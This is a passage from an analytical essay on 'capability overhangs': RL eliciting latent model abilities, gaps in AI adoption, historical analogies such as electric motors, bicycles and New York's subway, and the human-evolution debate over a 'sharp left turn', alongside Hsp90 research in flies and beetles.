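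Suppose, for example, that the original model has a 5% chance of solving each of 100 problems on any attempt. It solves about 5 on the first attempt and almost all of them within 256 attempts each. Training then makes it solve 60 of them every time and the other 40 never. Its first-attempt score rises from about 5 to 60, but its score over 256 attempts falls from about 100 to 60.

Yue and colleagues checked whether the original models were just guessing. They read the original model's reasoning on 25 very hard school problems that it had sometimes answered correctly, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. The result also held for programming, where guessing is unlikely to pass every test. They also found that the original model was quite likely to produce the kind of answers the trained model gave, though they checked this on only two problems. By contrast, a model that learned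 from a stronger model's written solutions did better than the original model it was trained from at every number of attempts.

This is good evidence that reinforcement learning, as academics practiced it in early 2025, mostly made existing abilities more reliable. It doesn't show what much longer runs can do, a question Yue and colleagues left open.

A second set of experiments seemed to show even more clearly that the ability was already there. "Spurious Rewards" (Shao et al., 2025) rewarded answers at random. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, the maths model Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 percentage points on the MATH-500 test with random rewards and 29.1 points with correct ones. Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so nearly three quarters of the gain must have had some other source. Two other model families, Llama and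 OLMo2, gained little or got worse.

The review sets out three competing explanations. The first is a side effect of the training method, which limits how far one update can change a token's probability. If the limit is a fifth, a token with a 1% probability can rise only to 1.2%, but a token at 90% would have a ceiling of 108%, so the limit never applies to it. Random updates could then gradually favour whatever the model already tends to do, and Qwen's habit of reasoning in a style like computer code happens to suit maths.

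The second explanation is that Qwen had seen the test. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On a fresh test, only correct rewards gave steady gains. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) supports this explanation, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identifies layers of the network that seem to switch the model from reasoning to recall. If this explanation is right, the hidden ability that the training released was partly memory of the answers.

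The third explanation is that random rewards can help stronger models even without contamination. The side effect in the first explanation may be too small to matter, and some models outside the Qwen family also improved. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that random rewards mainly change how varied a model's outputs are, and that the paper's training problems do not appear in Qwen's listed sources. The studies used different prompts, settings and models, so the dispute is still open. However, the gains from random rewards largely vanished on the 2025 AIME, so memorization seems to explain much of Qwen's improvement.

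Other researchers have found that reinforcement learning can extend a model's abilities. ProRL, a 2025 project, is the best-known example of doing this with longer, carefully controlled runs. Cai and colleagues instead added a little help from a stronger model. They gave the weaker model 256 attempts at each problem to find the ones at or just beyond its limit, trained it on the stronger model's solutions to 20 of those, and then used ordinary reinforcement learning. They repeated this three times.

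With about 60 worked solutions, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points across five models and three maths tests, at a small fraction of the cost of training a model. Ordinary reinforcement learning alone lowered it by 0.5 points, which fits what Yue and colleagues found.

It is less clear that they created a new ability. If a model's chance of solving a problem rises from 0.1% to 1% per attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) rises from 23% to 92%, although it could already solve the problem before. The limit of 256 attempts is a practical choice, and Yue and colleagues note that with an astronomical number of attempts even random text would contain the right answer. These experiments therefore can't sharply distinguish a model that never solves a problem from one that solves it once in a thousand attempts.

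For people who test models for dangerous abilities, whether training reveals an ability or adds a new one may matter less than how much effort it takes to get that ability. If training raises a model's chance of success from 2% to 60%, the average number of attempts needed for one success drops from 50 to fewer than 2. Somebody with an automatic checker could already have used the 2% version, while everyone else gets the ability only after the training. Testers who give a model one attempt with a plain prompt will miss both cases. Davidson and colleagues suggest a safety buffer, in which developers apply protections at a lower level of measured ability than the one they consider dangerous, to allow for improvements found after release.

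## Abilities people are not yet using

Some abilities go unused even though everyone knows about them. The accountants in the Larkfield example all knew that its model could reconcile accounts, but only one firm in twenty used it for that. Since late 2025, executives at the large AI companies have mostly used "overhang" to mean this kind of gap.

On 18 January 2026 OpenAI defined the capability overhang as the gap between what AI systems can do and the value that most people, businesses and countries get from them. Three days later, during the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos, it released a report, *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026), which defines the overhang slightly differently, as the gap between what AI tools can do and how typical users use them.

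Suppose a law firm has AI draft every letter, and a partner then rewrites each one from scratch. The firm uses AI a great deal but gets hardly any value from it, so it has almost no overhang if the term means unused capability and a large one if it means unrealized value.

### What OpenAI measured

Neither gap is easy to measure, so OpenAI counted reasoning tokens, the text that a reasoning model produces while it works towards an answer. It called the total "thinking capabilities" and compared people on the same $20-a-month plan, ChatGPT Plus:

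| Comparison | Reasoning tokens per person | Reasoning tokens per message |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy user (95th percentile) and median user | 7 times as many | Almost 3 times |
| Average OpenAI employee and typical Plus user | 15 times | More than 5 times |
| Leading countries and lagging countries | 3 times | Not given |

Roughly speaking, heavy users send two or three times as many messages as typical users, and each message leads to more reasoning.

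The sevenfold ratio compares heavy users with typical users, not with what the AI could do. Suppose a typical user uses 100,000 reasoning tokens a month and a heavy user 700,000. If OpenAI released a far better model and nobody changed their habits, the overhang would grow but the ratio would still be seven. If the heavy users cut back to 400,000, the ratio would drop to four, although nobody would be getting more out of AI. OpenAI concedes in a footnote that the ratio is an imperfect proxy because it does not measure the most the tools can do.

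Token counts don't measure value either, since a badly worded question can use more tokens than a good one. OpenAI cites a survey of 9,000 workers at almost 100 companies, in which people who used more of ChatGPT's advanced features reported saving more time. The features may save time, but the same pattern would appear if some jobs suit AI better than others. *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications*, an article on the German technology site heise, objects that OpenAI treats heavier use of reasoning as higher productivity and doesn't mention that OpenAI would benefit most from heavier use.

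Differences in who subscribes may also skew comparisons between countries. Plus subscribers in Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam use more reasoning on average than those in many richer countries, which OpenAI takes as a sign that advanced use is not confined to wealthy places. But OpenAI also acknowledges that $20 a month is a larger share of income in poorer countries, so the people who pay it may be unusually keen. If only a country's programmers think the subscription is worth the money, the country's average will be high however little everyone else uses AI.

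OpenAI reports that among people who use the business version of ChatGPT at least once a month, 19% have never used it for data analysis, 14% have never used reasoning and 12% have never used search. Most have therefore tried each feature at least once, but that doesn't mean they use it for their work.

### Who is selling what

The companies that warn about unused abilities also sell ways to use them. George Osborne, a former British chancellor who now runs OpenAI's programme for governments, warned in *How countries can end the capability overhang* (Osborne, 2026) that a few countries could pull ahead in ways that others would struggle to reverse. In the same article, he announced that OpenAI was expanding what it offers governments, including programmes for schools, health and cybersecurity. In *Closing the capability gap between frontier AI and everyday use in 2026*, Fidji Simo, who leads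 OpenAI's product business, described the company's plan to address the overhang. The plan is a list of products, including a personal "super-assistant", automation for businesses and an automated teammate for programmers. The diagnosis may still be right, but the companies' commercial interest in it is a reason to look for other evidence.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wrote about a "model overhang" in a blog post that GamesRadar dates to 29 December 2025. ITPro takes him to mean that AI is improving faster than teams can learn to use it. The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Nadella argues AI's real problem isn't capability* describes the overhang more broadly, including hidden capabilities that people will unlock later with new prompts or fine-tuning. TechSpot reported at the time that many functions of Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant built into Windows and Office, still did not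 work as advertised, which is another possible reason for not using them.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also combined the two meanings. At Davos, he told Kantrowitz in *Inside Google DeepMind’s AI Strategy* that today's models have a "huge capability overhang" that even their makers may not fully know about. He went straight on to product opportunities for Google, such as an inbox that deals with email by itself. In a World Economic Forum session, he advised students to become very good at using AI tools because the people building them were too busy to explore everything the tools could do.

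Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, uses the narrower term "product overhang." In Platformer's *Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer*, he describes it as a case where a model can do something but nobody has built a product that lets it. When he joined Anthropic in September 2024, most AI coding tools completed lines of code inside an editor. He spent a couple of days building a simple program that ran in a terminal, a text-only window for typing commands, and gave it to colleagues. A fifth of Anthropic's engineers used the first internal release on its first day, and Cherny's interviewer had read that half were using it within five days.

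Cherny's version at least identifies the binding constraint, so somebody can test it by building the product. His own example is less clear-cut, because he also says that the best Anthropic's model could do at the time was "fancy autocomplete". Later models were much better, so some of Claude Code's success came from abilities that did not exist when he had the idea.

### Work that AI could do and work that it does

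Anthropic tried to measure the gap directly in a study of the American labour market in March 2026. The researchers combined three sources:

1. A government-sponsored database, O*NET, lists the tasks that make up about 800 occupations.
2. A 2023 study by Eloundou and colleagues rated whether a language model could make each task at least twice as fast. A task scored 1 if the model could do this alone, 0.5 if it needed extra software and 0 if it could not.
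3. Anthropic's own records show which tasks people use Claude for at work.

In computing and mathematical jobs, 94% of tasks were rated as possible for AI, but Claude covered only 33%. Computer programmers had the highest coverage of any occupation, at 75%, and data entry workers had 67%. Coverage was zero for 30% of all workers, including cooks, lifeguards and motorcycle mechanics.

The difference between 94% and 33% is large, but it isn't a clean measure of unused ability, because the study gives full weight to a task that Claude does automatically and half weight to one where it helps a person. In a job with four equally long tasks, Claude might do one alone, help with two and have no part in the fourth. Coverage would then be (1 + ½ + ½ + 0) / 4, or 50%, even though the worker uses AI in three-quarters of the job. Someone who used Claude as a helper in every task would also score 50%.

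The study leaves out people who do the same work with ChatGPT or Copilot, which makes the gap look too big. But its ratings of what AI could do date from early 2023, and models have improved a lot since then, which makes the gap look too small. "Twice as fast" is also a weaker standard than AI being able to do the task unaided. A survey by somebody who doesn't sell AI, with ratings of current models and records from all the main products, would be useful.

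A single percentage can mislead. For example, Eloundou and colleagues gave the top score to authorising repeat prescriptions and passing the details to pharmacies. Anthropic agreed that a model could speed this up but had never observed Claude doing it. Anthropic's researchers suggest that legal limits, the need for particular software or human checks, and the models' own limitations can keep AI out of such work.

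### Reasons for not using an ability

The last of those explanations is a problem for the idea of an overhang. If a model does a job well in a demonstration but not reliably enough for daily work, the useful ability is partly missing, and training customers won't supply it.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, have developed this objection into a general theory. They think AI will transform the economy, but over decades, as electricity did. Narayanan's slides for *AI as Normal Technology* distinguish between inventing a method, making products, and spreading those products through society. Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, illustrates this with law firms. One company creates a language model, another turns it into a tool for legal research, and somebody then has to persuade the firms to adopt it. Each stage takes time, and a high test score for the model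 doesn't show that the tool works well.

Their main technical reason is what they call the "capability-reliability gap", which Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* discusses as a major barrier to useful AI agents. A simple calculation shows why it matters. Suppose a task takes a person T minutes, a model gets it right with probability p, and checking its answer takes c minutes. If the answer is wrong, the person does the task from the beginning. Then:

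average time saved = p × T − c

OpenAI reported in January that leading models could do about 70% of the tasks in GDPval, its test of office work, as well as industry experts. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of success on a one-hour task, and a person redoes the task when it fails. If checking the model's work takes 10 minutes, using it saves 32 minutes on average. If checking takes 50 minutes, because a lawyer has to look up every legal citation, using the model loses 8 minutes, so the lawyer is sensible to ignore it. If reliability rises to 95%, the same lawyer saves 7 minutes. Slow improvement in a model can therefore cause a fairly sudden change in whether people use it for a given task, though the timing will differ between tasks.

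This assumes that checking catches every mistake. When it doesn't, someone has to bear the consequences of the mistakes it misses, and a doctor or an auditor may be personally liable.

An average score also doesn't show how predictable an agent's failures are. Suppose two agents each succeed 70% of the time. If one always completes the same 70 tasks out of 100 and fails at the other 30, its users can learn which tasks to give it. Users of the other have to check everything, because it has a 70% chance of success on every task. In a 2026 paper described by the Berkman Klein Center (2026), Kapoor, Narayanan and their co-authors propose measuring reliability separately from accuracy, because reliability has improved more slowly.

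Demonstrations can make an ability look more available than it is. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt, for $916.92. In *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out that the prompt was many thousands of lines long, and that Google had not released it, the code or the records of the run. A customer who types one line into the same product should therefore not expect the same result. Rabanser and colleagues still regard the project as further evidence that agents can work for very long periods on certain tasks.

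Other obstacles have little to do with the model. Much of what a firm knows is in its employees' heads, as Second Thoughts notes, so a new AI system can't read how the firm does things. Large companies may also have to reorganise. Nadella said at Davos that new firms could build their routines around AI from the start, while big ones had to cope with its effects on whole departments, according to Fortune (2026).

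Some people also leave an ability unused because they don't need it. Ethan Mollick, a business professor, wrote enthusiastically about having Claude prepare a morning briefing from his calendar and email. One reader replied that he could do this himself in seconds, that he would have to check the briefing three times anyway, and that he would rather cancel a meeting than let AI prepare him for it.

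### Better products as a way round the obstacles

Mollick blames the chat window for much of the gap. In One Useful Thing's *Claude Dispatch and the Power of Interfaces*, he describes an experiment in which financial professionals used GPT-4o to help value a company. They became more productive, but its long answers and offers to discuss new topics overwhelmed them and seemed to cancel out part of the gain. Less experienced workers suffered most. Mollick expects every better interface to feel like a leap in AI's abilities, even when the model has not changed.

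This is the best reply to the objection, because one product can remove several obstacles at once. Suppose there are four: connecting the AI to a firm's files, learning to instruct it, checking its work and getting permission to use it. If each obstacle independently stops half of all firms, only one firm in sixteen can go ahead. Removing one obstacle raises that to one in eight. A product that removes the first three raises it to one in two, which is eight times as many firms as could go ahead with all four in place.

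Agents already do some of this. Anthropic's Cowork, a version of Claude Code for office workers, can open a person's files and connect to dozens of programs. Where no connection exists, it can operate the mouse and keyboard, so the firm does not have to rebuild its software first. Mollick used his phone to have it find a newer version of a graph and put it into his presentation, though he found its control of the computer error-prone. OpenClaw, a free agent that people instruct through ordinary messaging apps, spread even faster. It also solves a company's integration problem, but Mollick calls it a "security nightmare", which gives the company's lawyers a new reason to reject it.

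Agents have spread furthest in programming. Cherny told Fortune (2026) that Claude Code now writes all of Anthropic's code, and that the company was writing eight times as much code as at the start of the year. When he asked a couple of hundred startup founders whether AI wrote all their code, about half raised their hands. Only one said it wrote none.

These people were probably the easiest to convince, and their work suits AI unusually well. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, agrees that there is a capability overhang, but in Microsoft's *Five ways we’re confusing AI capability and AI reality* he warns against expecting "crazy fast deployment everywhere". A coding agent can find out within seconds whether its program runs, but an agent that suggests a particle physics experiment has to wait for people to build and operate very expensive equipment. Scott adds that faster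 coding often just exposes the next bottleneck, and that producing more does not mean producing anything valuable.

Cherny's description of his own job supports this. He used to spend about half his day typing code and the rest talking to users, planning and debugging. If AI reduced the coding time to zero and changed nothing else, he could do twice as much work, no matter how much more code the company produced. He also says coding is "solved" only for the fairly simple programs he works on, and that models still make mistakes in the huge, complicated programs some of Anthropic's customers have.

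### Electric motors and chatbots

Factories took decades to make good use of electricity. The economic historian Paul David described the delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), when people were wondering why computers had done so little for productivity. Thomas Edison's companies opened power stations in London and New York in 1882. In 1900, electric motors supplied a little under 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and it took roughly another twenty years for them to supply half of that power.

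A steam-powered factory usually had one big engine, which turned long shafts under the ceilings. Belts ran from the shafts down to the machines. Builders often stacked several floors around the engine, and managers had to put machines where the shafts could reach them. Many early adopters of electricity replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor but kept the shafts and belts, and they gained fairly little from the change.

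The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, stop one without stopping the rest, and use lighter, single-storey buildings. But this required a new factory, and owners whose old factories still made money had good reason to wait. Fast-growing industries moved first because they were putting up new buildings anyway, much as Nadella expects new firms to do with AI. Cheaper electricity also helped. Productivity in American manufacturing grew unusually fast in the 1920s, and David credits electric motors with a good part of the acceleration.

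So the gap closed suddenly for individual factories but slowly for the country. Suppose there are 100 factories, each producing 1 unit, and rebuilding doubles a factory's output at once. If five owners rebuild each year, total output rises by 5 units a year, from 100 to 200 over twenty years. It would jump only if most of the owners rebuilt at the same time.

The forty-year delay also overstates how much capacity was being wasted, because power was expensive at first and good small motors came later. Cherny makes the same point about tractors. He says they appeared in the 1890s but did not outnumber horses on American farms until the 1960s. Early tractors were expensive, farmers had to learn to use them, and a machine that worked for wheat might be useless for corn, so a farmer who kept his horses in 1900 was not passing up a tractor as good as later ones.

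Consumers have taken up chatbots far faster than factories took up electricity. ChatGPT reached more than 800 million weekly users in under three years, according to Simo. Anyone with a phone can try a chatbot within a minute, without asking a manager or rearranging machinery. However, the count of weekly users includes people who use ChatGPT only a little, while David's figures measure how much of the work electricity was doing. OpenAI itself complains that many of its users have barely gone beyond the simplest uses.

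An AI company can give all its customers a better model on the same day, which no maker of electric motors could do. Tasks that one person can hand over to AI without anybody's permission could therefore change very quickly, while hospitals and banks take years to change theirs. Criminals don't need permission either. Kapoor and Narayanan expect slow economic change, but they accept in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that an attacker can do harm without going through slow organisational adoption. A tool that makes an existing ability easy to use might reach fraudsters well before the bank they are targeting has finished testing it.

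## Late inventions, unread knowledge and human evolution

Factory owners who kept their steam engines in 1900 at least knew that electric motors existed. In other cases, people went for centuries without machines they apparently had the materials to build, or scientists published two halves of a discovery and nobody put them together. Writers on these cases seldom use the word "overhang", but several describe something close to it.

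### Bicycles and other late inventions

The bicycle is a simple machine, but it took its modern form only in the 1880s. Crawford (2019), who writes about the history of technology, asked why nobody had built one much earlier, though he never calls the delay an overhang.

Engineers had been sketching human-powered vehicles since the early 1400s, and inventors built several in the eighteenth century. Nearly all of them were four-wheeled carriages, which were probably too heavy to be practical. In 1817 Karl von Drais, a forestry official in Baden, tried putting one wheel behind the other. His wooden machine had iron tyres and no pedals, so the rider pushed off the ground with his feet. It reached 12 miles an hour. The machine became a fad in Europe in 1818 and 1819, and then people lost interest.

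Bicycles with pedals caught on only in the 1860s. Makers attached the pedals directly to the front wheel, so one turn of the pedals gave one turn of the wheel. In general:

distance per pedal turn = π × wheel diameter × gear ratio

A bicycle with no gears and a wheel 70 centimetres across travels 2.2 metres per turn of the pedals, so riding it is slow and tiring. Around 1870 makers enlarged the front wheel. A wheel 1.5 metres across covers 4.7 metres per turn, but the rider sits high and can fly over the front if he stops suddenly. With a chain and a gear ratio of 3, the smaller wheel covers 6.6 metres per turn of the pedals. John Starley produced the first commercially successful bicycle with a chain in 1885, and John Dunlop introduced inflatable tyres three years later.

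Whether the parts had long been good enough depends on the bicycle. The Romans could probably have made Drais's machine, which needed only wood, iron and decent wheels. But Crawford thinks a bicycle that many people would buy probably needed nineteenth-century materials, such as light, consistent chains and rubber tyres. The 1888 bicycle used a brand-new kind of tyre, so little of its delay can have been an overhang. Drais's machine is a better candidate, though at first it led only to a two-year fad.

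Good roads may have been another missing input. IEEE Spectrum's *It Took the Bicycle 200 Years to Find Its Way* cites the shortage of hard surfaces and the weight of Drais's design, but calls it puzzling that pedals took so long to appear in an age of locomotives and steamships. Crawford thinks roads mattered less, since they improved only after bicycles were common, partly because cyclists demanded it.

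The flying shuttle is a cleaner example. In 1733 John Kay sped up the shuttle, which carries thread across a loom, by adding some wood and string. People had been weaving without this improvement for about five thousand years. Crawford quotes the historian Anton Howes, who says that Kay needed no science or special skill. Competitors copied the device at once. The cotton gin, a wooden box with a wire mesh and a toothed drum, was so simple that plantation owners made their own copies once they knew the idea.

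The flying shuttle seems to have come late because nobody had thought of it. Crawford suspects a deeper cause, because a society needs enough spare wealth to support people who tinker, and a culture in which they want to. Drais, for example, had a comfortable post and plenty of free time. If Crawford is right, even the weavers lacked something they needed, and someone who considered only their wood and string would have forecast the shuttle thousands of years too early.

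### New York's forty-year wait for a subway

London opened a subway in 1863, so the technology already existed when New York made its first serious attempt to build one in 1866. New York's trains did not run until 1904. Jeffrey Heninger recounts this history in AI Impacts' *Historical Note* and calls the subway "a potential example of technological overhang".

Between 1864 and 1902, sixteen companies won charters to build a subway in New York. The businessmen who could have paid for it wanted a return of at least 6% a year and expected to earn that more easily from railways between cities. Tammany Hall, the political machine that dominated the city, was mostly indifferent, and so were the state legislators, whose voters mostly lived in the countryside. The streetcar and elevated railway companies did not want a competitor. Some winning bidders were fronts for people who wanted to prevent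 a subway.

In 1893 the labour unions proposed a referendum, and over 75% of voters later supported a subway. But the city did not find a builder that most of its factions would accept until 1900, and the first line then took four years to build.

In the discussion of Heninger's post, a reader objected that a practical subway needed powerful electric motors, which engineers developed only around 1890. That would make New York about twelve years late, not forty. Heninger answered that steam trains already ran through tunnels in London and Baltimore, despite the smoke, and that stationary engines could have pulled trains by cable. But he agreed that the overhang was limited to New York and was not a "global technological overhang", because other cities kept improving their urban railways in the meantime.

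By 1900 New York could buy electric trains because engineers elsewhere had developed them. If every city had stopped work on urban railways in 1866, New York would probably have opened a much worse subway in 1904.

Heninger also suggests a way to check for an overhang, using old timetables for the trip from 59th Street to South Ferry, at the southern tip of Manhattan. If journey times fell in the 1870s as the elevated lines opened, stayed flat for twenty years and then dropped sharply in 1904, that would fit the idea. He did not collect the timetables. His figures for average speeds in the 1920s suggest that the drop was real but modest:

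| | Miles per hour | Minutes for a five-mile trip |
|---|---|---|
| Streetcar | 8 | 38 |
| Elevated railway | 14 | 21 |
| Local subway train | 15 | 20 |
| Express subway train | 25 | 12 |

Reformers had hoped that the line would let poor immigrants leave the slums of the Lower East Side and commute from cheaper districts, but by the time it opened, land was too expensive even at the northern end of Manhattan. That opportunity was gone, like the projects that Myers's indebted firm had to pass up.

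### Medical papers that nobody had read together

In Raynaud's syndrome, small blood vessels in the fingers close when they get cold. By the mid-1980s researchers had published evidence for both of these statements:

1. Fish oil in the diet can make blood less viscous, meaning thinner.
2. Some patients with Raynaud's syndrome have unusually viscous blood.

In 1986, Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, pointed out that two groups of medical articles together suggest that fish oil might help patients with Raynaud's. He called such overlooked connections "undiscovered public knowledge"; he does not use the word "overhang". *Two medical literatures that are logically but not bibliographically connected* (Swanson, 1987) compares 25 articles about the effects of fish oil on blood with 34 articles about how similar changes might help Raynaud's patients. Citations did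 not link the two groups, even though they were logically connected.

The connection did not prove that fish oil works. The effect on viscosity might be too small to matter, or thick blood might be a symptom of the disease rather than a cause. Ralph Digiacomo, Joel Kremer and Dhiraj Shah of Albany Medical College tested the treatment on 32 patients and published the full results in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989). Patients took twelve capsules of either fish oil or olive oil a day, and neither they nor the researchers knew which. The researchers then cooled the patients' fingers and timed how long the blood kept flowing.

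After six weeks of fish oil, the median time had risen from 31.3 minutes to 46.5. The treatment helped patients whose Raynaud's had no underlying cause, but not those whose Raynaud's was caused by another disease. Among patients with no underlying cause, five of the eleven who took fish oil stopped having attacks in the test, compared with one of the nine who took olive oil. If fish oil had no effect, a difference at least this favourable would occur by chance about 12% of the time, so this was encouraging evidence from a small trial.

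In a letter to an information science journal, Swanson presented the trial as support for his method. The trial supports his hypothesis about fish oil, but it is weaker evidence that the connection would have gone unnoticed without him, since the Albany researchers may have thought of the treatment themselves.

How many more such connections are there? Swanson and Smalheiser (1996), in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, argue that possible connections multiply much faster than the literature does. With n specialties, the number of pairs is:

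pairs = n(n − 1) / 2

There are 499,500 possible pairs among 1,000 specialties and almost two million among 2,000. Most pairs presumably have no useful connection, but nobody can read enough to be sure.

In ten years Swanson and Smalheiser found seven examples. In one, eleven indirect links suggested that a lack of magnesium might contribute to migraine, and more than twelve research groups later reported evidence for this. In another, doctors had some evidence that the drug indomethacin protects against Alzheimer's disease, but other research implied that it could make patients' thinking worse.

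Their program looked for words that appeared in the titles of both groups of papers, and someone who knew the subject well then had to judge which matches were meaningful. Gordon and Lindsay (1996), in *Toward discovery support systems*, reproduced the fish-oil discovery with their own computer methods, although they already knew what they were looking for.

Better search would not make all unread knowledge usable at once, because some of it would still need testing. If a program produced 1,000 plausible treatments overnight and hospitals could run 50 extra trials a year, testing them all would take twenty years. The same limit would apply to much of the unused experimental data on Yudkowsky's 2008 list of overhangs, wherever an idea drawn from that data needs a new experiment.

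### Why human abilities grew so quickly

Humans and chimpanzees share most of their DNA, and their brains have broadly the same parts, yet only humans build cities and computers. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that a few late changes to the brain might therefore have made a fairly capable mind vastly more capable, and that an AI might cross a similar threshold. He called this only a light suggestion, because the two lineages separated long enough ago for a great many changes to accumulate.

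Brain size alone does not explain the timing of technological progress. *Homo erectus* made much the same stone tools for over a million years, and the fastest progress came after human brains had stopped growing, so some other input must have been missing earlier.

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that the missing input was culture. "Sharp left turn" means a sudden jump in an AI's general abilities that makes the methods for keeping it safe stop working. In Pope's account, an animal learns throughout its life, but nearly all of that learning is lost when it dies, and only its genes carry information to the next generation. Once people could teach their children much of what they knew, learning began to accumulate.

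Pope estimates the gap by assuming that a brain updates twice a second. Over a twenty-year generation, a brain would update about 1.2 billion times, while the genes update once. Even if only one ten-thousandth of what people learn enters their culture, culture would advance roughly 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution. These numbers are very rough, since nobody knows how to compare a change in a brain with a change in a species' genes. But even if the estimate is a thousand times too high, culture would still advance about 100 times as fast.

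A simple model shows how a modest change in teaching could have had such a large effect. Suppose each generation discovers 1 unit of knowledge and passes on a share r of everything it knows. Knowledge then settles at the level K where K = 1 + rK, so:

K = 1 / (1 − r)

| Share passed on | Knowledge it settles at |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 90% | 10 |
| 99% | 100 |

Going from 0% to 50% only doubles what people know, while going from 90% to 99% multiplies it by ten. But after the change from 90% to 99%, people need about 69 generations, or 1,400 years, to get halfway to the new level.

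Pope calls the human gap a "massive resource overhang" and doubts that AI research contains a similar one, on the order of a billionfold. But if his account is right, humans had a capacity to learn that kept going to waste, rather than a stock of knowledge waiting to be used, because each generation's learning died with it. Culture stopped the waste but could not recover what was already lost.

Pope argues that developers train AI differently, putting most of their computation into one big training run instead of spreading it over millions of small learners that are later deleted. They usually train each new model from scratch, but each uses far more compute than the last. If every model takes five times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier ones together took 1/5 + 1/25 + 1/125 + …, or a quarter of what the newest took. In that case, even a perfect way of reusing old training runs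 would add only 25% to the newest model's compute.

One critic replied that AI does waste learning in another way. In 2023 a user could explain something new to GPT-4, but the model would not retain it in a new chat. This is a fair point, but the waste is much smaller than Pope's billionfold figure for humans. A model that uses as much computation serving customers as it used in training generates only about three times as many tokens as it trained on. Developers might still gain a lot by teaching models to learn from all that work, especially as some of it would be more useful than ordinary web text.

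The same critic questioned Pope's biology, because many animals already pass on information by imitation, parental teaching and other means, and it would be odd if evolution had not already exploited such a large gain. Perhaps culture itself was new, and once ideas could spread and compete, people found fire, language and trade much faster than genetic evolution could have produced them. The simple model makes the two views easier to reconcile, since animals that pass on half of what they learn would not gain much from it. But nobody has measured how much of their learning our ancestors passed on, so even if Pope's mechanism is right, it is unclear how suddenly it took effect.

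Another reader pointed out that human abilities jumped a second time after people took up farming, long after culture began. Larger populations make more discoveries, and writing preserves more of them, so the same mechanism might explain both jumps. In that case, removing one constraint still left others limiting what people could do.

In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects to Pope's broader conclusion that evolution has nothing to tell us about AI. He argues that if human abilities had grown slowly and steadily for millions of years, people would have taken that as a reason to expect gradual progress in AI, so the jump that did happen must be at least slight evidence against gradual progress. He also asks why the gap has to be a billionfold to be dangerous, and compares AIs that help build better AIs with people who teach other people.

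Pope accepts that AI research by AIs could cause a fast takeoff, but he expects it to be less abrupt than the human jump and thinks researchers can study it in advance with existing systems. He and Mowshowitz therefore disagree mostly about how fast it would be and how much warning people would have. Pope has the better case about the gap's size, as there is little reason to expect one as large as the human gap in AI. But Mowshowitz is right that a much smaller gap could still matter, and estimating its size requires evidence about AI research rather than human evolution.

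### Hidden mutations in flies and beetles

Biology also has a case in which mutations really do build up unseen. In the 1950s the biologist Conrad Waddington kept fruit fly pupae at 40 °C for a few hours, and some of them grew into flies with new wing shapes. He bred from these flies, and eventually their descendants had the new wings without any heat. The mutations responsible had apparently already been in the original flies.

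Suzanne Rutherford and Susan Lindquist found a possible explanation in 1998. A protein called Hsp90 helps other proteins fold into the right shape, including some that mutations have made unstable. *These ‘master’ proteins protect us from deadly mutations* (Ball, 2026) describes how they crossed ordinary laboratory flies with flies that had a faulty Hsp90 gene. About 1.7% of the offspring had defects such as missing eyes, deformed abdomens or misshapen legs. Heat can have a similar effect, because it damages so many proteins that Hsp90 cannot keep up.

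Biologists call Hsp90 a "capacitor", after the electrical component that stores and releases charge. The idea is very close to an "overhang", though they do not use that word. In UChicago Medicine's *First molecular mechanism for promoting evolutionary change* (1998), Lindquist said the finding explained how species that had kept the same form for ages could evolve new traits when conditions changed.

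However, the vast majority of traits released this way in animals are harmful, according to *HSP90 as an evolutionary capacitor drives adaptive eye size reduction via atonal* (Sayed, Şahin and colleagues, 2025). Researchers who tested the deformed eyes from the 1998 experiment found no benefit in any environment they tried.

Sayed and colleagues did find one useful trait, in flour beetles. Blocking Hsp90 produced some beetles with small eyes, and the trait continued in later generations whose Hsp90 was normal. Under constant light, small-eyed pairs averaged 24.3 offspring, about a third more than the 18.3 for normal-eyed pairs. Under ordinary cycles of light and dark, there was no real difference.

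Some biologists doubt that Rutherford and Lindquist released a stock of existing mutations. *Silencing of Transposable Elements by piRNAs in Drosophila* argues that the flies' defects more likely came from new mutations, because Hsp90 also helps suppress pieces of DNA that insert themselves in new places. *Hsp90 depletion goes wild* answers that halving Hsp90 activity, as the 1998 experiment did, seems to reveal old mutations without causing new ones. The beetle results support this answer. Sayed and colleagues blocked Hsp90 by two different methods and got small eyes from the same gene both times, which would be unlikely if the mutations were new and random.

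It's also unclear that Hsp90 mainly hides mutations. *Modifiers of the Genotype–Phenotype Map* (Schell, Mullis and Ehrenreich, 2016) describes an experiment on yeast strains that had accumulated mutations with very little natural selection. Impairing Hsp90 made these strains more alike, so Hsp90 must often have been helping mutations to have an effect. Impairing it in wild strains made them more different.

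Natural selection can explain both results. Suppose 60 harmful mutations have an effect only when Hsp90 works and 40 only when it fails. In the wild, selection removes 50 of the 60, because their effects are visible, and leaves the 40 alone. A researcher who then disables Hsp90 will see 10 effects disappear and 40 appear, and may conclude that Hsp90 mostly hides mutations. In yeast that has not been through selection, 60 would disappear and 40 would appear. The hidden mutations in wild animals may therefore be real, but seem unusually numerous because selection has already removed many of the mutations with visible effects.

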